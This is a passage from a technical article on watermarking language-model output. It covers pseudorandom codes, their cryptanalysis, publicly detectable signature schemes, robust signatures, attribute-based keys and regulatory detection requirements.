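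Alrabiah and colleagues also explain why a robust, undetectable watermark necessarily involves a pseudorandom code. When a user asks a watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", the sequence must look random to outsiders, and the detector must recognise it even after some words have changed. The model is therefore producing codewords of a pseudorandom code.

### The codes on real text

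Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, ran what they believe is the first implementation of the Christ–Gunn watermark on a real language model. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to generate texts of 1,024 tokens, with 18 bits per token and three positions per check. The detector did not find the watermark at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, or at 1.2. At 1.4 it found 60% of the watermarks, but the texts often mixed languages. It found more at higher temperatures, where the texts were almost unreadable.

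By a rough calculation, ordinary text is far from detectable this way. Alrabiah and colleagues put the entropy of typical model output at about one bit per word. If each 18-bit token contains one bit of entropy, the text can match its codeword in at most about 53% of its bits. With three positions per check, the 17,510 checks in this experiment would then yield at most one or two more passes than expected by chance, while the count typically varies by about 66 by chance alone, so lowering the detection threshold would not help. Using one bit per token would spread the entropy over fewer bits, but a 1,024-token text would then hold a code of only 1,024 bits, and short codes are easier to break.

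Even the longer codes are not very secure. Wang and colleagues found that for codes of up to $2^{17}$ bits, the best attack takes at most about $2^{75}$ steps, while cryptographers usually aim for $2^{128}$. Under some settings, an outsider could detect the watermark with about four million operations. Better key generation and careful parameters help, but reaching the usual level of security would take codes of more than $2^{24}$ bits, which is over half a million tokens even at an optimistic 32 bits per token.

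These attacks do not refute the assumptions, which concern what happens as codes grow. But the sparse checks remain a weakness even in long codes. To survive a constant rate of errors, a check can involve only about $\log n$ positions, so there are roughly $n^{\log n}$ possible checks, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential for large $n$. Christ, Golowich and colleagues observe that every earlier pseudorandom code had a weakness of this kind.

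### Codes without sparse checks

Their own construction starts from a standard error-correcting code, the Reed–Solomon code. It secretly shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols at each position, and it adds noise. The *permuted codes conjecture* holds that the results look random, plausibly even to attackers with far more time than the earlier codes could withstand. The conjecture is new, but it follows from the "permuted puzzles" conjecture, which cryptographers had used for private database searches. Christ, Golowich and colleagues proved that some simple classes of attack fail, and showed that the conjecture would be false in general if any one of the three steps were left out.

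The new codes also handle deliberate insertions and deletions. Golowich and Moitra built a code for such edits in 2024, but it used a large alphabet, so the watermark needed far more entropy per word than real text has. The new codes use a binary alphabet and tolerate a constant rate of edits, even from an editor who has the detection key and unlimited computing power.

That constant may be tiny. For text with entropy $\alpha$ per token, the theorem guarantees detection up to an edit rate of roughly $\alpha^7$, ignoring constants and logarithms. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about one edit in ten million tokens. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* builds on these codes, and its guarantee also covers only a small constant fraction of edits.

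Unlike the Christ–Gunn codes, the permuted codes need a secret key to make codewords as well as to detect them. Christ, Golowich and colleagues do not know how to make the encoding public. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) addresses public encoding and edit errors together.

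## Can anyone check for the watermark without being able to forge it?

In every scheme so far, the detector needs a secret key, so only the provider and people it trusts can run it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues describe two problems with this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wants to know whether a model wrote the summary of their medical record must show that summary to the provider. And if someone accuses a company's model of having produced harmful text, a court has to take the company's word for the test result.

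Publishing the key would solve both problems, but in most schemes anyone who can detect the watermark can also add it to other text. An attacker could then watermark large amounts of text that the model never wrote, and a provider could no longer disown a text by pointing out that it has no watermark.

Digital signatures separate the ability to check from the ability to forge. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature, a short string of bits, for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message. Without the secret key, nobody can make a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. A publicly detectable watermark hides such a signature in the text.

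### Hiding a signature

The scheme by Fairoze and colleagues uses three hash functions, $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$. A random string $r$, published with the public key, goes into every hash. Generation has five steps.

1. The software samples a first block $t$ of $\ell$ tokens from the model in the ordinary way.
2. It hashes the block with $H_1$ and signs the result.
3. It encodes the signature with an error-correcting code.
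4. It hashes the first block again, this time with $H_2$, and uses the result to mask the encoded signature.
5. For each bit of the masked string, it samples another block of $\ell$ tokens and hashes it with $H_3$. If the hash is the wrong bit, the software discards the block and samples a new one.

The masked string is therefore

$$c = H_2(r, t) \oplus \text{Encode}(\text{Sign}(H_1(r, t)))$$

The detector hashes the later blocks to read off $c$. It then computes the mask from the first block, removes it, corrects any errors and checks the signature. If the signature's starting position is unknown, the detector tries every position.

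The scheme needs error correction because the text sometimes has only one plausible continuation. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word will be "Rex", and if "Rex" gives the wrong bit, resampling won't help. After a set number of attempts, the software keeps the best block it found and leaves the error for the detector to correct.

The mask protects the distribution of the text by hiding the error-correcting code's regular patterns, which would otherwise show up in the model's choices. Each bit of $c$ looks like a fair coin flip to anyone without $r$. Suppose the blocks that hash to 1 have a total probability of 50% under the model. Then flipping a coin and sampling a block that hashes to the chosen bit gives exactly the same distribution as sampling a block directly. If their total probability were 60%, the software would still choose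 them only half the time, which would distort the text.

The proof therefore assumes that every block has at least $\alpha$ bits of *min-entropy*, which means no continuation has a probability above $2^{-\alpha}$. With so many possible continuations, a random hash function almost always splits their probability nearly evenly. At $\alpha = 20$, where no continuation has a probability above about one in a million, the split is almost always within 0.3 percentage points of 50–50.

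### How much text does a signature need?

In the implementation, a signature takes 328 bits, or 360 with error correction that can repair two errors. Blocks are measured in characters (16 or 32 per block) rather than tokens, because splitting a text into tokens again does not always give the same tokens. The figures in the table cover the first block and the 328-bit signature, at an assumed four characters per token.

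| Characters per block | Bits per block | Total characters | Tokens, calculated | Tokens, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5,264 | about 1,300 | about 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 | 2,640 | about 660 | about 1,000 |
| 32 | 2 | 5,280 | about 1,300 | about 2,000 |

The reported lengths don't closely match the arithmetic, but either way one signature needs an essay's worth of text. A shorter answer can't carry this watermark, whereas a statistical watermark only gets weaker as the text gets shorter.

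Such short blocks also contain far less entropy than the assumption requires. Sixteen characters are about four tokens, and Alpaca-7B generates about one bit of entropy per token. At that rate, a block would need at least 20 tokens to reach $\alpha = 20$, and a signature with one bit per block would need about 6,600 tokens.

Fairoze and colleagues tested whether their watermark lowers quality by having GPT-4 Turbo grade 250 completions per setting from Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores varied widely, and the average for every setting, with or without a watermark, was between 27 and 40. These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, but they are weak evidence that the distribution is unchanged. The software also changed the distribution by stopping the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete.

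Resampling slows generation. The software needs two attempts per block on average to match one bit and four to match two, so putting two bits in each block halves the length of text needed for the same expected work. A third bit would raise the work by a third. In the experiments, generation was slower than without a watermark, but about twice as fast as with the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which has to convert every token to bits. Allowing two errors made the slowest runs much faster, because the software no longer got stuck on predictable passages. Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the older scheme, though the new detector was given the signature's starting position.

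### What the public key gives away

As with any published key, people can use this one to tell the watermarked model from the original, but publishing it doesn't make the text worse for other purposes. People without the key can't detect the watermark as long as the entropy assumption holds. Fairoze and colleagues call this guarantee distortion-freeness, although it covers many queries, not just a single response.

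The theorem guarantees only that an attacker with the public key and any number of watermarked texts cannot get a new text flagged unless it shares at least $\ell$ consecutive tokens with real output. The required overlap is a single block, or 16 characters in the shortest setting, because the signature covers just the first block.

An attacker can exploit this by copying the first block of a real response and using the public detector to read off the masked string $c$. They then sample text from another model, block by block, until the hashes produce the same string. The signature is valid, so the detector flags the whole passage, although the provider's model wrote only the first few words. Fairoze and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish their claim that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine text. They do say that the scheme can be adapted to require a longer overlap, for example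 by signing a longer opening.

The watermark is also easy to remove. Each hash covers all the earlier blocks that carry the same signature, so changing one character near the start scrambles most of the bits after it. The theorem guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch twice as long as a signature survives, about 2,000 tokens in the most compact setting.

### Should a watermark survive editing at all?

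A watermark for catching plagiarism should survive as much editing as possible, but this robustness can be a drawback when the watermark is used to decide who is responsible for a text. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn imagine an attacker who gets a harmless text from a model and changes a few words to make it offensive. A robust detector would still flag the result, and the provider would get the blame.

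They therefore propose two detectors for the same text. One tolerates edits and is meant for detecting plagiarism, while the other, AttrText, is deliberately sensitive to edits and uses a public key. As the model writes, the software signs the text so far and hides the signature in the text that follows, using a pseudorandom code that can carry a message. AttrText recovers the signature and returns the passage that matches the model's output word for word.

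In *Two Halves Make a Whole*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that a single yes-or-no detector cannot be both robust and sound. They measure changes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Robustness requires the detector to flag every text within distance $d$ of real output. Soundness requires that nobody can produce a flagged text at distance $d$ or more. A text at exactly distance $d$ would then have to be both flagged and not flagged.

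This result depends on the two conditions overlapping at $d$. If the detector had to flag texts up to distance 10 and reject those at distance 11 or more, the argument would not apply. So the theorem does not rule out a watermark that tolerates some edits and resists forgery. The harder problem, as in Christ and Gunn's example, is that changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

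Fan and colleagues also use two watermarks. A pattern that survives edits runs through most of the text, and the last part carries a signature of everything before it. If the detector finds only the pattern, they conclude that someone has altered the model's text. But the pattern comes from a public constant and a public hash function, so anyone can put it in their own writing. The method also raises the probabilities of tokens with the right hash, much like a green list, so it changes the model's distribution.

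### Signatures that tolerate small changes

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) presents a detector that both tolerates edits and resists forgery. It uses a *robust signature*, which stays valid for any message close to the signed one, whereas an ordinary signature becomes invalid if a single bit of the message changes. Nobody can make the robust signature valid for a message that is far from the signed one.

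To build one, the signer computes a special hash, $h(y)$, of the message $y$ and signs it with an ordinary signature. Anyone who has $h(y)$ and the hash of another text can tell whether the two texts differ in more than a set fraction of their bits. The verifier checks the signature on $h(y)$, then compares $h(y)$ with the hash of the text being checked.

The verifier can also recover the original $y$ if the hash combines the results of many parity checks on $y$ with an ordinary hash of $y$. The verifier runs the same parity checks on the edited text, and the differences leave only a few possible sets of changed bits. The verifier then uses the ordinary hash to identify the right set. If the edited text is 10110110 and the verifier finds that the sixth bit changed, the original was 10110010. A teacher could then see the passage a student started from and judge whether the changes were substantial.

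The watermarking software divides a response into long blocks and hides a robust signature of each block in the next one. The detector flags a passage if all its blocks are close to consecutive blocks of one real response. Conversely, a flagged passage is guaranteed to match real output in every block except the last, because no later block carries a signature for it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters less in a longer chain, where the last block is a smaller part of the text.

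The scheme is robust only to substitutions. Extra text before or after the copied passage doesn't prevent detection, since the detector tries every starting point, but an insertion or deletion inside the passage shifts the bits that follow. Lin and colleagues concede that this leaves out many ways of removing a watermark, and think that robust signatures for insertions and deletions are within reach.

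The number of substitutions the watermark survives depends on who may check it. The version with a public detector hides its signatures using a variant of Fairoze and colleagues' method in which each hash covers only its own small block, so an edit spoils only one bit of the hidden signature. But the first small block in each long block must stay unchanged because it determines the mask, and most of the other small blocks must stay unchanged too. Someone can therefore remove the watermark by changing one word in every small block.

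The version with a secret detector tolerates a constant fraction of changed bits, but needs text with very high entropy. It uses pseudorandom codes that carry a message, which tolerate errors in fewer than a quarter of the bits, including errors caused by the model's own choices. A bit with probability $p$ of being 1 disagrees with the codeword with probability $\tfrac12 - \min(p, 1-p)$. Keeping the average below a quarter requires at least half a bit of entropy per bit of text, and the theorem's condition is stricter. Ordinary model output has only about 0.06 bits of entropy per bit of text, assuming one bit of entropy per 17-bit token. The protection against forgery does not depend on entropy, but the signature cannot be read from text with too little of it.

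### Keys that work for only some texts

A public detector also helps people who want to remove a watermark, since they can edit a text and test it again until the detector stops flagging it. And it lets anyone scan a person's posts to learn which topics they use AI for. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) gives these as reasons to hand out limited detection keys instead.

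In this scheme, a classifier assigns each response one or more attributes, such as its subject. The provider's master key detects the watermark in every response, while other keys work only for responses with certain attributes. At an academic conference, for example, the chair for medicine could check medical submissions but could not tell a watermarked economics paper from ordinary model output. Authors would have no key.

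The software first writes a draft to determine the subject. It feeds the subject into a pseudorandom function, derives the key of a pseudorandom code from the result, and writes the final answer using a codeword. The chair's key is a restricted version of the function that gives the right results only for permitted subjects. Two answers to the same prompt must therefore nearly always be assigned the same subject, and small edits must not change it.

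Anyone who holds a limited key can still forge the watermark for the subject it covers. The secret used to detect a subject's codewords can also be used to make them, so the chair for medicine could plant the watermark in a medical text. The soundness guarantee applies only to texts outside the key's scope, and only to attackers who have not seen any watermarked output.

Huang and colleagues tested a prototype on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, with five subjects. The right key detected 86–98% of the responses on its subject. The other keys wrongly flagged 14–33%, which the paper attributes to the high false-positive rate of its code. With error rates like these, a positive result isn't enough to fairly accuse an author. The detector also has to run the language model to recompute its probabilities, so a provider would have to share the model or run the test itself. Watermarking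 a 400-token answer raised generation time from 5.6 to 10.5 seconds.

### Who can check in practice?

The text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use derive from Aaronson's secret-key design, so neither company can publish its key without letting others forge its watermark. Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, but people can use it to detect only watermarks made with keys they have. To check for Google's own watermark, they need Google's help. In May 2025, Google announced a web service for this, SynthID Detector, and offered access first to journalists, media professionals and researchers through a waiting list.

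Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated. It does not require them to let everyone run the detector. In December 2025, the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice on marking, which called for companies to offer a free public detector or an interface to one. A company that offers an interface can keep its key secret, but users would have to show the company their text and trust its answer.
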